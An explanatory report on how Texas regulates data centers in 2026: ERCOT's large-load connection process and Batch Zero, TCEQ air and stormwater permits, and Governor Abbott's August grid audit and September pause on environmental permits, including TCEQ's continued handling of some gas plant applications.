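# How Texas Resumed Data Center Permits Before Its New Governor Took Office

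## Which approvals a data center needs in Texas

In November 2026, Texas resumed issuing environmental permits for data centers after a pause of less than two months. Governor Greg Abbott had just lost re-election, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium. A separate pause on connecting data centers to the state's main power grid stayed in force. Different agencies approve environmental permits and grid connections under different laws, and some projects need only the environmental permit.

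### How much power a data center draws

A data center is a secure warehouse full of computers that run online services, from video streaming to financial transactions. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* traces the first American data centers to the 1940s. The growth of AI has since made them more numerous and much larger.

Engineers measure a site's power draw in megawatts (MW), and one megawatt is enough for about 250 Texas homes at the hours of highest demand. A medium-sized data center in Houston draws 60 MW, as much as about 15,000 homes, and covers 350,000 square feet, or about six football fields. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit that runs the grid serving most of the state, calls a customer a "large load" if it asks to draw at least 75 MW. ERCOT (2026) estimates that this is enough for 18,750 homes. The comparison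 understates what a data center uses over a year, because its computers run around the clock while a home reaches its peak only on the hottest afternoons.

The biggest AI projects need gigawatts (GW), or thousands of megawatts, of power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a typical nuclear reactor, according to *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026). Demand on the whole ERCOT grid reached 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026, a record at the time. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that it averaged 74.5 GW in the week of 22 August. By then, developers had proposed projects that would need far more than that. *Large Load Update* (Henry) reported 80 proposals of more than 1 GW each when ERCOT was studying less than half as much demand as it is now. Those 80 alone would need more power than the entire grid's average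 demand in that August week.

### Connecting to the grid

ERCOT manages about 90 percent of the state's power and serves some 27 million customers, according to CultureMap Dallas' *ERCOT braces for record-breaking power demand across Texas this summer* (2026). El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas belong to other grids. ERCOT plans and operates the network, while local utilities own the wires and physically connect customers. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC), whose members the governor appoints, regulates both. The PUC must approve ERCOT's rules before they become final, and it also writes the terms on which utilities connect large customers.

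A data center below 75 MW deals mainly with its local utility. Chad Seely, a senior vice president of ERCOT, told the PUC in August 2026 that ERCOT had no authority to stop projects of 25 to 75 MW, and KERA News counted more than 150 of those. A large load has to go through ERCOT, which studies whether the lines and substations can carry the extra demand. The project stays on a list called the interconnection queue until that work is complete.

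A company has only had to fill in an information form to join ERCOT's queue, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). ERCOT had designed its process for 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025 and nearly 200 more in the first quarter of 2026. By June the queue held more than 438 GW, almost 90 percent of it for data centers. By late summer it had reached 474 GW, about five times the record demand.

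Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. Matthew Boms, who heads the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, told Texas Public Radio that speculators were joining the queue without doing the work needed to finance and build anything, and that the state had to separate real projects from "paper projects". ERCOT has similar doubts about its preliminary April forecast, which included more than 250 GW of large loads and put peak demand in 2032 at about 368 GW. It considers that figure wrong. Any count of projects in the queue therefore overstates how many a pause on connections could delay.

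Until 2026, ERCOT studied grid connection requests one at a time. Each new project changed conditions on nearby lines and could invalidate finished studies of projects further along, forcing ERCOT to repeat them. To solve this, ERCOT designed Batch Zero, a single study of the large loads that are far enough along, which it uses to decide how much grid capacity each can have. ERCOT's board adopted the plan on 2 June 2026, and the PUC approved it on 18 June. No other American grid operator had allocated capacity to large customers this way.

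Developers had until 10 July to hand in their technical studies. Most also had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), which comes to $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus. ERCOT then sorts the projects into classes:

- A **base load** has already passed earlier studies, and in many cases keeps the capacity that those studies gave it.
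- A **studied load** has done only part of that work. The joint study may give it all the capacity it asked for, a share of it, or nothing until a later batch.
- An **excluded load** has to wait for a later batch. Applications for the next one open in summer 2027.

ERCOT planned to tell developers their class on 7 August 2026 and their capacity in spring 2027. Developers would then have until about June 2027 to post financial security and prove they controlled their sites. ERCOT would publish the final plan for new transmission lines that fall. Abbott's letter of 3 August, which ordered an audit of data centers before any further connections, disrupted the 7 August date. Even on the original schedule, developers whose loads were being studied would not have learned their allocations until after the next governor took office on 19 January.

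A developer can shorten the wait by needing less power from the grid. If it generates power on site, it may subtract that output from the transmission capacity it needs. Alternatively, it may connect before utilities finish all the new lines if it agrees to let ERCOT automatically reduce its power use when nearby lines are overloaded.

These procedures are based on Senate Bill 6, a June 2025 state law that sets conditions for connecting any large load to the ERCOT grid. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) lists the conditions. A customer must show that it owns, leases or has another legal interest in its site. It must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, contribute to the utility's cost of connecting it and make a financial commitment toward the transmission lines it will need. It must also disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas whose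 approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The utility can pass that information to ERCOT, so the disclosure should reveal developers who have requested connections for the same project in several places.

The law also applies to data centers after they connect. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly every service it can buy on the market, it may order that large customers with backup generators run them or use less power. Large customers that connect after 2025, with exceptions for some critical industry, must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when it has to impose blackouts. Large customers can also bid to be paid for cutting back through a separate service, with at least 24 hours' notice.

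Under the law, a data center needs the PUC's approval to connect to an existing power plant and take its output before it reaches the public grid. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the PUC then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the PUC misses its deadline, the law treats the arrangement as approved. The PUC has since adopted a rule with the same time limits, which the Texas Secretary of State published.

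Senate Bill 6 left many of the amounts and deadlines to the PUC, which settled them only on 18 September 2026, during the grid pause. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the PUC had dropped a non-refundable fee from its March draft and allowed more time for delayed projects. *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the dropped fee was $50,000 per megawatt and that the study fee is a flat $100,000, the least the law allows. A customer may now fall 24 months behind schedule, rather than the draft's six, before its utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT. For a one-gigawatt campus, the study fee is $100 per megawatt, which seems unlikely to deter many speculators.

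### Environmental permits

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), whose commissioners the governor also appoints, oversees a data center's air emissions, wastewater, hazardous material storage and water use, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). The air permits matter most here. Large data centers keep diesel generators for blackouts, and a growing number plan to run their own gas-fired power plants. Anyone who wants to build a new source of air pollution in Texas needs TCEQ's authorization before starting. The type of authorization depends on the equipment and how many tons of pollutant it will emit, according to TCEQ's *Air Permitting Fact Sheet* (2026).

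The permit by rule is the lightest form of authorization, though the smallest sources need none. TCEQ has written 108 of these permits, each with set conditions for a particular kind of operation, and an operator that meets the conditions can claim or register one. The operation's emissions must stay below 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides or carbon monoxide, with lower limits for other pollutants, such as 25 tons of sulfur dioxide and 10 tons of the finest particles. A data center's emergency diesel engines may fit under these limits even when it has dozens of them with a combined capacity above 150 MW, as the lawyer Tracy Hester pointed out in *The Great Power Secession* (2026), an essay on off-grid power.

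A standard permit covers a whole class of facilities, and an operator whose plant qualifies registers under it. TCEQ has had one for electric generating units since 2007. It issued another, for units that burn natural gas, on 30 January 2025. According to TCEQ's *Announcements for New Source Review*, the owner may use the electricity or sell it to the grid. TCEQ had proposed that permit for piston engines only, not turbines. The public could comment when TCEQ drew up these permits, but Hester notes that individual registrations require no notice to neighbors and carry no right to a hearing. Hester cites an estimate by the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, that about two dozen of the roughly 130 gas plants proposed in Texas will use this route.

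A plant that qualifies for neither goes through New Source Review, a case-by-case review by TCEQ. Staff check the emissions figures, the health effects beyond the property line and whether the applicant will use the best available control technology. When the review requires public notice, the applicant publishes it and puts up signs, which opens a 30-day comment period. A second round may follow. The largest sources must also meet federal requirements. In areas that meet federal air standards, they need a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit, which involves additional modeling. In areas that fail the standards, they need a nonattainment permit, which requires the lowest achievable emission rate and emission reductions acquired by the owner to offset the new pollution.

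| Air authorization | Typical use at a data center | Public notice | TCEQ's target time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Emergency diesel generators | None | 45 days |
| Standard permit for generating units | Smaller gas plants | None | 45 days |
| New Source Review, case by case | Gas plants that do not fit a standard permit | One or two 30-day comment periods where required | 285 days |
| Federal New Source Review | The largest gas plants | As for case-by-case review | 365 days |

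Major sites also need a federal operating permit, but this rarely delays a project because the owner only has to submit a short application before starting the plant.

TCEQ sometimes issues permits much faster than its targets. Applicants can pay a surcharge that funds overtime and contract reviewers. As an example of full federal review, Hester cites a 519 MW gas-engine plant that reportedly received its permit three weeks after applying. But three weeks is shorter than a single 30-day comment period, so the plant may well have gone through a less demanding review.

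Public notice also lets opponents seek a contested case hearing, which resembles a small trial, with evidence and cross-examination before an administrative law judge. *Find, Track & Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers* (Guerra and Rose, 2026) explains the procedure for residents. For an air permit, they must request the hearing during the comment period. TCEQ grants one only to people with a personal stake in the outcome, which in practice generally means those who live within a mile of the project. After the hearing, the commissioners make the final decision and need not follow the judge's recommendation.

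Even if a resident gets a hearing, Guerra and Rose write, TCEQ will not consider matters such as noise, light, traffic, flooding, land use or whether the applicant has any water. They write as campaigners, but Hester agrees that TCEQ has no jurisdiction over noise and very little over groundwater pumping. Guerra and Rose also warn of developers who divide a large plant into phases, obtain small permits without notice and add the remaining engines later. They argue that such permits violate the federal Clean Air Act and are void from the start. Residents may have even less opportunity to object in future, since the US Environmental Protection Agency has proposed letting states drop public participation for smaller sources.

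Construction requires a separate permit for stormwater, the rain that carries soil and debris off the site. TCEQ uses a general permit, which sets the same conditions for construction sites across the state. The builder files a notice that it intends to follow those conditions and does not go through an individual review. Guerra and Rose say this process has essentially no public input, whereas for wastewater discharge permits, residents get two notices and a chance to seek a hearing. The stormwater permit is the easiest for a developer to get and usually among the first it needs, because it applies to clearing and grading the land. A tally of TCEQ permits for data centers can therefore include both a routine construction notice and the authorization for a power plant of several gigawatts.

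### Data centers with their own power plants

ERCOT's process exists to protect the public grid. To avoid that process, some developers build a behind-the-meter plant, a power station on the site that supplies the computers directly. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, though its owner may still have to register with the PUC, according to a statement on Batch Zero in Texas Energy Report (2026). A site that keeps a connection for backup or extra supply still has to go through ERCOT if it wants 75 MW or more from the grid, even if it has a large plant of its own.

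A data center that goes off the grid still needs environmental permits. A gas plant emits the same pollution whether it supplies the grid or only the data center next to it, and federal and Texas clean air laws apply either way. If anything, an off-grid developer needs more environmental permitting, since a grid-connected data center may need air authorization only for its backup diesel generators.

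These private plants can be very large. The developer Pacifico Energy says TCEQ has authorized it to build 7.65 GW of gas-fired generation on a single ranch in Pecos County, in West Texas. In February 2026, TCEQ's commissioners approved 90 gas turbines for Project Matador, outside Amarillo, and a month later its developer applied for permits to add another 5 GW. Hester reports that data centers would directly use nearly half of the gas-plant capacity now proposed in Texas.

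Speed is a large part of the appeal of building off the grid. New transmission projects take five to seven years, and Hester adds that a fully separate site avoids ERCOT's connection costs and can't be ordered to cut its electricity use. In Hester's view, Senate Bill 6 turned a way of avoiding the queue into a strategy for leaving the grid altogether. Hester made that argument in July, when the PUC was still considering a stricter draft, and the softer September rule weakens the part about cost. The delays are still a good reason to leave the grid, but off-grid developers also face a long wait, because manufacturers of heavy gas turbines are quoting delivery dates in the 2030s.

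Texas has no state law on where power plants may go and no general requirement for an environmental review. For an off-grid data center campus, the main state approval is in practice an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). A pause on grid connections does not stop such a project, but a pause on TCEQ permits can. A TCEQ pause can also affect grid-connected data centers that still need permits for their generators or building sites.

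Texas counties can do little to block a project because they have no zoning power unless the state has expressly granted it, as Public Citizen's *Texas Data Center Policy Guide* explains. Keith Lutz, who heads the government of Medina County, near San Antonio, said in Texas Public Radio's *Data center growth is migrating to rural areas in the state* that counties have no authority to stop a data center. His county relies on the conditions it can attach to tax incentives.

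## How Abbott went from courting data centers to pausing them, November 2025 to August 2026

### The tax exemption and the Google announcement

The state has its own tax incentive for data centers. In 2013 the Legislature exempted them from sales tax on their equipment for 15 years if they had at least 100,000 square feet, invested $200 million and created 20 permanent jobs. Two years later it considered House Bill 2712, a longer exemption for larger sites. According to the House Research Organization's *HB 2712* (2015), an analysis for legislators, supporters argued that data centers cluster, so those that Texas attracted would bring more. Opponents replied that companies were already coming because of the state's central location and skilled workforce.

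The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2712* (2015) took effect on 10 June 2015, in Abbott's first year as governor. It exempts large data centers from state sales tax for 20 years on their servers, software, cooling systems, generators and electricity. To qualify, a site must have at least 250,000 square feet and contract for at least 20 MW of transmission capacity. The companies behind it must invest $500 million within five years and create 40 jobs that pay at least 120 percent of the county's average wage. The job requirement does not rise with the investment, so a $10 billion campus also needs to create only 40 jobs.

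Ursula Parks, then director of the Legislative Budget Board, expected the bill to have no significant cost for several two-year budgets. Sites that large already qualified for the 15-year exemption, so she reasoned that the longer one would cost the state more only after the fifteenth year. That was a fair estimate of the bill's added cost, but the total cost of the exemption grew far larger. Red River Radio (2026) reported that lawmakers had expected data center tax breaks to cost about $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget. In April 2026 the state comptroller's office put the cost at $3.2 billion over the next two years, which The Texas Tribune (2026) called a likely underestimate.

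Abbott was still promoting data centers in late 2025. On 14 November he joined Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Midlothian, near Dallas, to announce that the company would invest $40 billion in Texas, its largest investment in any state. Pichai said it would bring three new data center campuses. Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott, Google Announce $40 Billion Investment In Texas* (2025). He also said Texas would be the "centerpiece" of Google's AI data centers worldwide, a remark that FOX 4's *Abbott proposes ban on rural data centers after shifting stance* cited the next summer.

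### The June letter and the speech in Bullard

Seven months after the Google event, Abbott began to make demands of the industry. In his letter of 10 June 2026 to Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the PUC, and Pablo Vegas, chief executive of ERCOT, he told the PUC to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need and to ensure that connecting them would lower household electricity bills. Lowering bills is harder than keeping them from rising, because a new customer lowers other people's bills only if it contributes more to the grid than it costs to serve. The PUC and ERCOT had until 17 July to report on their existing powers and recommend new laws, and the PUC had until 31 July to start reducing what households pay for transmission.

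Abbott promised to work with the Legislature in 2027 on further requirements. Data centers would have to add generating capacity to the state, use water-efficient cooling and report their electricity and water use every year. They would also have to reduce their effect on neighbors through measures such as quieter equipment and setbacks (minimum distances from nearby property). Eleven years to the day after House Bill 2712 took effect, Abbott also pledged to repeal the sales tax exemption.

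The letter did not stop or delay any projects. The Texas Tribune reported that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group representing many of the largest technology companies, welcomed the proposals and said the industry already followed many of the practices. The Tribune also noted that Abbott had proposed no new powers for counties.

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) summarized the agencies' reply on 24 July and credited Abbott with prompting their work. Some of that work predated his letter. For example, the list includes a new process for screening connection requests that appears to be Batch Zero, which ERCOT's board had adopted on 2 June. The agencies also recommended a law requiring data centers to register with them, so that the state would have accurate information about water and electricity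 use.

By then Abbott had gone further in public, telling supporters in Bullard, in East Texas, on 30 June, "We must prohibit them from building AI data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods," according to FOX 26 Houston's *Abbott wants to prohibit building of data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods* (2026). His campaign said that everything he said there matched the June letter, but the letter contains only setbacks, noise reduction and similar measures, not a ban.

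It is unclear how much Abbott wanted to prohibit. *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for ban on data center development* (Goldenstein and Guo, 2026) reported that developers plan to build nearly half of the state's future data centers outside any city or town. A ban on all of those would have changed the industry in Texas, but a ban on building next to rural homes might have affected only a few.

### The order of 3 August

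Abbott's next letter did stop projects. On 3 August he directed the PUC and ERCOT to complete "a comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centers in ERCOT's connection process before approving any more. He told them to refuse a connection to any project that failed to comply. Abbott set no deadline for the audit and cited no law that lets a governor halt connections.

He gave two main reasons. The requests in ERCOT's queue, speculative ones included, added up to about 474 GW. Some data centers had also failed to answer a PUC survey about their water and power use, which he said made it harder for officials to make informed decisions. To prepare for new laws, he wanted five kinds of information from every project:

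- the tax breaks, grants and other public money it has received or expects
- how much electricity it will use, both over a year and at its peak, and how much it plans to generate itself
- how much water it will use, where the water will come from and how the site will cool its computers
- what it is doing about noise, light, traffic and other effects on its neighbors
- who owns and controls it

Abbott asked for these details but set no new limits. A developer could apparently report plans to use large amounts of a town's drinking water and still comply with the letter.

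### Which surveys the companies ignored

The response rates that officials and reporters gave that summer came from two surveys. The PUC and the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, ran the one that Abbott mentioned in August. It opened on 2 April 2026, and 28 companies had answered by the time of a legislative hearing in June. The Texas Tribune reported that the PUC had notified 377, so about 7 percent had responded. This is the source of Abbott's claim that fewer than 10 percent did.

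Those 28 companies had answered for 92 sites, which makes the response look better. Hunt (2026), in *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*, compared the 92 sites with the state's 341 data centers and put the response rate at less than a third. Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, put it below 30 percent, probably using the same figures. Both rates are rough because the 92 sites include cryptocurrency mines and unfinished sites.

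The 17 percent figure belongs to the Water Development Board's own annual survey, which asks about water use alone.

| Response rate | Survey | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 percent | PUC survey, voluntary | 28 of the 377 companies that the PUC notified |
| Under 30 percent, or under a third | The same PUC survey | 92 sites, compared with 341 data centers in the state |
| 17 percent | Water Development Board's annual survey, mandatory | Share of 341 data centers that had answered by late June |

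Abbott wrote in August that companies had failed to comply with the law behind the PUC survey, a provision of the state budget. But The Texas Tribune reported that the provision directed the PUC to carry out the study and left companies free to ignore it. Only the Water Development Board's survey is compulsory. Ignoring it is a misdemeanor with a maximum fine of $500, and the board leaves enforcement to local prosecutors.

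Response rates later improved. The PUC reopened its survey for ten days in July and ultimately received answers from 155 sites, about three-quarters of them data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. The Water Development Board's response rate had risen to 30 percent by 26 August. In a television interview that month, Abbott still said that fewer than 10 percent of companies had responded, a figure that may well have been out of date.

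The state may be partly to blame. Neither agency had a complete list of operators, so officials could not tell which ones had ignored the questions and which had never received them. Connie Corona, the PUC's executive director, said many operators worried about confidentiality. Even so, most data centers that the Water Development Board surveyed had not answered its questions after eight months.

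### How ERCOT carried out the order

ERCOT responded the same afternoon. In its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), it announced that it would not send out the Batch Zero classifications due on 7 August. It also stopped letting data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on their supply from the grid. ERCOT told the PUC that 17 such projects had passed every other step and were due to switch on by the end of 2026. Together they would draw about 6.6 GW at their peak, which they would take about five years to reach. The pause affected these 17 most directly, because the other requests in the queue of more than 1,800 projects were further from connecting.

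The delay to Batch Zero also affected factories and other large customers, because ERCOT held back everyone's classification. But ERCOT could still energize a factory that was ready.

ERCOT's rules committed it to the Batch Zero deadlines, so it needed the PUC's permission to miss them. The PUC gave permission on 20 August and granted two related requests. Under one of them, developers who heard late about a problem with their technical models would get the usual 24 days to fix it. These models show how a site's power use will behave on the grid. ERCOT had not finished checking them, and only about 18 percent of the 290 it had reviewed were acceptable the first time.

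The other request protected up to 23 projects that developers hoped to energize in the first half of 2027. Each project first had to go through a quarterly study of the grid's stability, which ERCOT's rules limited to projects with a final classification. The PUC let ERCOT include these projects before their classification was final, but they still had to pass the audit before energizing.

On 3 September, ERCOT sent utilities provisional classifications that depended on each project passing the audit. ERCOT senior vice president Chad Seely told the PUC that the full study of how much power each project can have would miss its deadline of 9 April 2027, Utility Dive reported.

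ERCOT split the audit into two parts. The first is an eligibility check on the roughly 300 large loads in Batch Zero, whether or not they are data centers. Developers had already declared that their projects met the entry rules, and ERCOT now asks them for evidence, which may include a deed or lease, purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, or contracts with builders. It also planned to visit some sites due to energize before April 2027. If the evidence does not match the declaration, the developer gets a chance to explain. A project loses its place in Batch Zero if it fails the check or its developer does not answer.

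Seely said that ERCOT had already planned a check similar to Abbott's audit during the Batch Zero study and moved it forward at his request, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The main change was that projects now had to pass the check before they could advance, while ERCOT had originally intended to check them during the study.

The second part is a community impact survey, which collects the five kinds of information that Abbott requested. It goes to about 500 developers of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more that have not yet energized. Ignoring it has much milder consequences. According to Mondaq, the answers do not affect a project's eligibility for Batch Zero, and ERCOT would only note a missing response in its report to the PUC. ERCOT planned to name those projects only in a confidential version of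 the report. Abbott, however, wrote in his letter that the agencies must deny any project that failed to comply with the audit.

| Type of project | Eligibility check | Community impact survey | Permission to energize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine, 75 MW or more | Yes | Yes | Paused |
| Other large load, such as a factory | Yes | No | Not paused |
| Data center or cryptocurrency mine, 25 to 75 MW | No | Yes | Not paused |

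ERCOT aimed to file reports on both parts by 10 December, a week before a PUC meeting. Under this timetable, no large data center would get permission to energize until after the November election.

### What the grid pause did not cover

The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), advised its clients that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development". Developers could keep building and apply for environmental permits while they waited for a connection. Several kinds of project did not have to wait at all:

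- **On-site power.** The pause did not apply to data centers that generate their own electricity and need no grid connection.
- **Projects already approved.** Data centers that already had approval to connect could go ahead, even if they were still under construction. This did not help the 17 projects that lacked only permission to energize.
- **Areas outside ERCOT.** The pause did not reach places on other grids, such as El Paso, where Meta was building a data center.
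- **Smaller data centers.** Projects of 25 to 75 MW could still connect through their local utilities. The 157 that ERCOT counted in April had a combined demand of almost 8.8 GW, more than the 17 stopped projects would draw at their peak.

Abbott said the pause applied statewide because the PUC has authority beyond the ERCOT grid, according to The Texas Tribune. But Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reported that parts of Texas outside ERCOT were exempt. That narrower reading fits Abbott's letter better, because the letter ordered an audit only of data centers in ERCOT's own process.

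### Reactions in August

Technology companies mostly supported the audit. Within about ten days at least 43 had endorsed it, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Abbott publicized their statements as proof that his approach was working. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition hoped the review would "showcase the good actors" in the industry and urged the agencies to move quickly. Michael Jewell, a lawyer who has represented large industrial companies, was not surprised by the support. He told the Tribune that public backlash already had the companies working on many of the same issues.

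The largest companies were also better able to wait. Arushi Sharma Frank, an investor, told Webb that the bigger projects in Batch Zero had solid financing and might wait out the pause. Smaller developers were already wavering. Landon Lill, a lawyer at the firm Baker Botts, said one client had asked whether it could withdraw and recover its security of $50,000 per megawatt. If enough small projects withdrew, the pause could help the large ones by leaving them more of the available power.

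Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, had already asked Abbott for a one-year moratorium and a special session of the Legislature. In the Texas Department of Agriculture's *Commissioner Miller* (2026), he welcomed the added scrutiny but called the order "more of a filter than a brake". He was blunter in *Texas ag commissioner says Gov. Abbott’s data center crackdown ‘doesn’t put the* (2026), from the San Antonio television station KSAT, saying that data centers could satisfy the audit with basic paperwork and that Abbott was trying to "gain favor with the voters".

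Hinojosa, then a state representative and Abbott's Democratic opponent, also thought the order was for show. She said that the pause "could be for one day" and that Abbott had taken millions from the heads of data center companies. She wanted a special session or a moratorium until the Legislature met in January. When the companies endorsed the audit, she argued that their support proved the rules served them rather than Texans. Goldenstein and Guo cite an E&E News estimate that Abbott had received more than $2 million since 2025 from people and companies linked to technology and AI, a wider group than the company heads Hinojosa mentioned.

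Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, thought both Abbott and the companies were putting on a performance. The timing supports him, since a Fox News poll four days before the order had put Abbott only one point ahead. But the pause had real effects. It stopped 17 projects that were nearly ready, and within three weeks ERCOT had set a timetable that would keep it in force until at least December, far longer than the single day Hinojosa had suggested. Miller underestimated the eligibility check, which could remove a project from Batch Zero. His view of the community impact survey was better supported, because a developer only had to answer it and could not lose its connection for using too much water.

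President Donald Trump objected for the opposite reason. In an interview published on 7 August, he said it was "a mistake" for Texas to turn away an industry that "could be bigger than oil", The Texas Tribune reported. Abbott's spokesman defended the pause by citing the low survey response. Later that month, Abbott said data center companies had "dug their own grave" and deserved the backlash, according to Axios' *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (2026).

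## The September halt on environmental permits and how well it held

### The letter to TCEQ

After the August order, a developer could still avoid the grid pause by building a power plant on site. Abbott moved to stop that on Monday, 21 September 2026, six weeks before the election. He wrote to Kelly Keel, TCEQ's outgoing executive director, telling the agency to "halt all permits sought by data centers". Lawyers at Bracewell quote the letter at length in The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026). The agency had to "pause the issuance" of any permit "related to data center projects" until ERCOT finished its review. Abbott also told every other state agency to hold back approvals for data centers.

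ERCOT's review was the audit that Abbott had ordered in August. ERCOT sent developers its community impact survey on 14 September, with answers and a notarized statement due by 12 October. On the day the survey went out, Abbott told the Texas Water Development Board to join the audit and find out how much water data centers would use, where they would get it and whether they were using efficient technology. He also told the board to enforce its annual water survey, which most data centers had ignored. A company that fails to return the water survey faces a $500 fine and becomes ineligible for water rights permits from TCEQ. On 24 September, the state attorney general opened an investigation into whether data centers were complying.

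Abbott's letter gave more than one condition for ending the pause. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) quotes his statement that TCEQ would issue no permits until data centers "complete the ERCOT and TWDB audits" (TWDB is the Texas Water Development Board). Elsewhere in the letter, Abbott mentioned only ERCOT's review. He told other agencies to wait until the PUC, ERCOT and the TWDB had the information they needed. That condition was easier to meet, because ERCOT could gather answers weeks before it finished a report on them. Abbott's staff gave a similar reason when they ended the pause in November. The letter set no end date, but ERCOT planned to report by 10 December, so Bracewell's lawyers expected the pause to last until mid-December.

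TCEQ then had to use the findings when deciding on permits. BIC Magazine's *Texas Governor Abbott directs TCEQ to halt data center permits* (2026) carried the governor's announcement. The announcement repeated his June demands on infrastructure costs, household bills and setbacks, and also told data centers to leave enough water for local communities. After the review, TCEQ could approve only audited data centers that followed these directives, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

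TCEQ probably could not have refused an air permit on those grounds. Under state law it "shall grant within a reasonable time" any air permit that meets the legal requirements, and a governor's letter does not change the law, as The National Law Review's *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers* (2026) pointed out. Those requirements concern emissions, health and pollution controls, not electricity bills. A developer whose project raised its neighbors' bills would probably have waited for the audit and then received its permit anyway. Abbott's order could therefore delay a permit much more easily than block it until the laws he had promised for 2027 were in force. He wrote that TCEQ would play "a vital role" after that.

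### Projects that the grid pause had missed

The September order had no minimum size and no exceptions for on-site power or places outside the ERCOT grid, so it applied to a 50 MW data center, a campus in El Paso and a site with its own gas plant, none of which the August order had stopped. It also applied to companies that were not building data centers. If a separate firm planned a power plant mainly to serve a data center, TCEQ had to hold back its permits too, because they were "related to" the data center project.

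Off-grid developers had the most to lose. Many had probably assumed that the audit would not cover sites without a grid connection, and Bracewell's lawyers thought the order might surprise some of them. Cobler also read the order as a response to the complaint that behind-the-meter projects could continue as before.

Abbott's reason for the delay fits off-grid projects poorly, however. He wrote that TCEQ needed information from the audits to make informed decisions, but ERCOT was collecting it only from developers who wanted to connect at least 25 MW to its grid. Off-grid campuses therefore had to wait for a review that would gather little or nothing about them. The Water Development Board, whose authority is statewide, could have filled this gap only for water.

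The order did not affect permits that developers already held. Companies have proposed several large campuses in Caldwell County, including Caldwell Valley Technology Park, which would cover about 3,000 acres and use more than 4 GW. Collins wrote in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits* that the order canceled none of these projects and that its effect on each would depend on which state approvals the developer already had.

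Abbott also left TCEQ to work out what pausing "issuance" meant. Bracewell's lawyers thought the agency could keep reviewing applications, and even take them through public comment, as long as it withheld the final permit. The pause was harder to apply to the lighter air authorizations. An operator can claim some permits by rule without any action by TCEQ, and a company that registers under a standard permit can start building within 45 days if the executive director does not object. TCEQ has no final decision to withhold in these cases, so its staff would have had to intervene to stop them.

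TCEQ first described the pause broadly. Its spokesman, Ryan Vise, said the agency had stopped issuing "all air and water permits and authorizations" for building infrastructure that directly supports data centers, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The word "authorizations" matters because TCEQ later defended some approvals by arguing that they were not operating permits.

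### The gas plants that kept advancing

On 22 September, the day after Abbott's letter, TCEQ mailed notices of preliminary approval for three large gas projects: NRG's Prairie Energy Center, VoltaGrid's ABI-1 power plant, and a data center with its own plant that Nexus is building in Hubbard, about an hour south of Dallas. TCEQ opened public comment periods on two of them in the following days. FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that studies the effects of the oil and gas industry, and Public Citizen found the notices in public records and published their findings on 19 October. Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott Ordered a Pause* (2026), a reprint of an Inside Climate News story, described the findings.

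After a preliminary approval, the public can still comment, and TCEQ still has to make a final decision on whether to issue the permit. Staff may well have prepared the three notices before Abbott wrote his letter, but that is a weaker excuse for the comment periods that opened days later.

Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied that "No permits have been approved" and that TCEQ would take no "proactive actions" toward approving any. On this view, the pause applied to the final decision but not to the work leading up to it. That was accurate for the three gas projects and consistent with Abbott's instruction to pause "issuance", but it is harder to reconcile with his instruction in the same letter that other agencies should not "move forward" with approvals.

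Abbott had asked TCEQ to report on its compliance by 19 October. Steven Schar, who had by then replaced Keel as interim executive director, wrote that staff were screening pending applications and that TCEQ had paused every application covered by the order. Yet the agency had received an application from Edged Energy for generators in Dallas on 6 October, and an engineer had finished an initial review three days later. On 16 October TCEQ issued a draft air permit for Sa01 Data Center, near Interstate 37, according to Texas Public Radio's *Despite Abbott moratorium, Texas kept on issuing data center permits* (2026). The screening may not have reached these projects, but nearly four weeks had passed since Abbott's letter.

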